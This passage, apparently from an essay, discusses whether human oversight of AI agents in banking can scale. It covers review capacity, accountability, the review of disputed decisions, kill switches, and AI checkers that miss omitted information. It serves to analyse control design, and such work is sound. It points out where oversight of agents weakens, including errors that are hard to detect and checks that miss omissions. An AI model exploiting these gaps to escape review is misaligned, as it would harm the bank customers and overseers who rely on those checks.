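Agents can be a good investment even when overseeing them is expensive. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. Oversight makes up a large share of the cost partly because the AI is so cheap.

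### Whether case-by-case review can scale

Banks and insurers warned the Bank of England about AI agents. The Bank recorded only that agents "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop, not that the concept had failed. The trade press made the warning sound dramatic, as in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

Members of the AI Consortium, a group of experts that the Bank convenes, have since made similar points. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members thought keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as agents move from the back office into work that faces the market. One member expected errors to become harder to detect. The June minutes (2026) record that members thought human review was widely relied on but might not be practical everywhere. They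 suggested more testing, including war games that simulate how a system might fail.

Suppose a bank's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, and staff have time to review 2,000. If the agents' work grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, staff can review only 2% of it instead of 20%. If they still try to review 20%, they have a tenth of the time for each case. The software company that doubled its output with AI had a milder version of this problem.

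The main argument for human review is that someone has to answer for what AI does. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, notes that legal scholars connect it with liability, procedural safeguards and people's right to self-determination, although some doubt that the law can make it meaningful. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. But Pan thinks a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls.

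Accountability is a good reason to have a named person responsible for each system, but a weak reason to have someone approve every action. An employee who has to approve 400 payments a day can't check them properly. If one goes wrong, the log will show that employee's name, even though the manager who set the workload had more control over the outcome. Making that manager accountable would give the bank a stronger reason to fix the problem.

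The argument for human review is much stronger when a customer disputes a decision, such as a loan refusal, because the bank's average error rate doesn't show whether that decision was right. Banks can review disputed decisions at scale because only some customers ask for a review. If 1% of 100,000 applicants contested the result and each review took half an hour, the bank would need 500 hours, compared with 50,000 hours to review every application. But customers who don't realise that something went wrong won't ask, so the bank still needs to check a sample of the undisputed decisions.

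The alternatives to case-by-case review also have problems. Some members of the Consortium worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for instance by blocking payments across the financial system. A bank therefore needs to decide in advance how it will keep payments moving after it switches off an agent.

AI can do some of the checking, and adding AI capacity is much easier than adding human reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, while together the systems found 93. A bank could catch more errors by using several different models, although Litvak didn't measure how many false alarms they raised.

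The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A bank could face the same problem with AI-written credit memos. If a memo doesn't mention that the borrower's largest customer has gone bankrupt, an AI that checks only the text may find nothing wrong, but a banker who knows the borrower might notice the omission.
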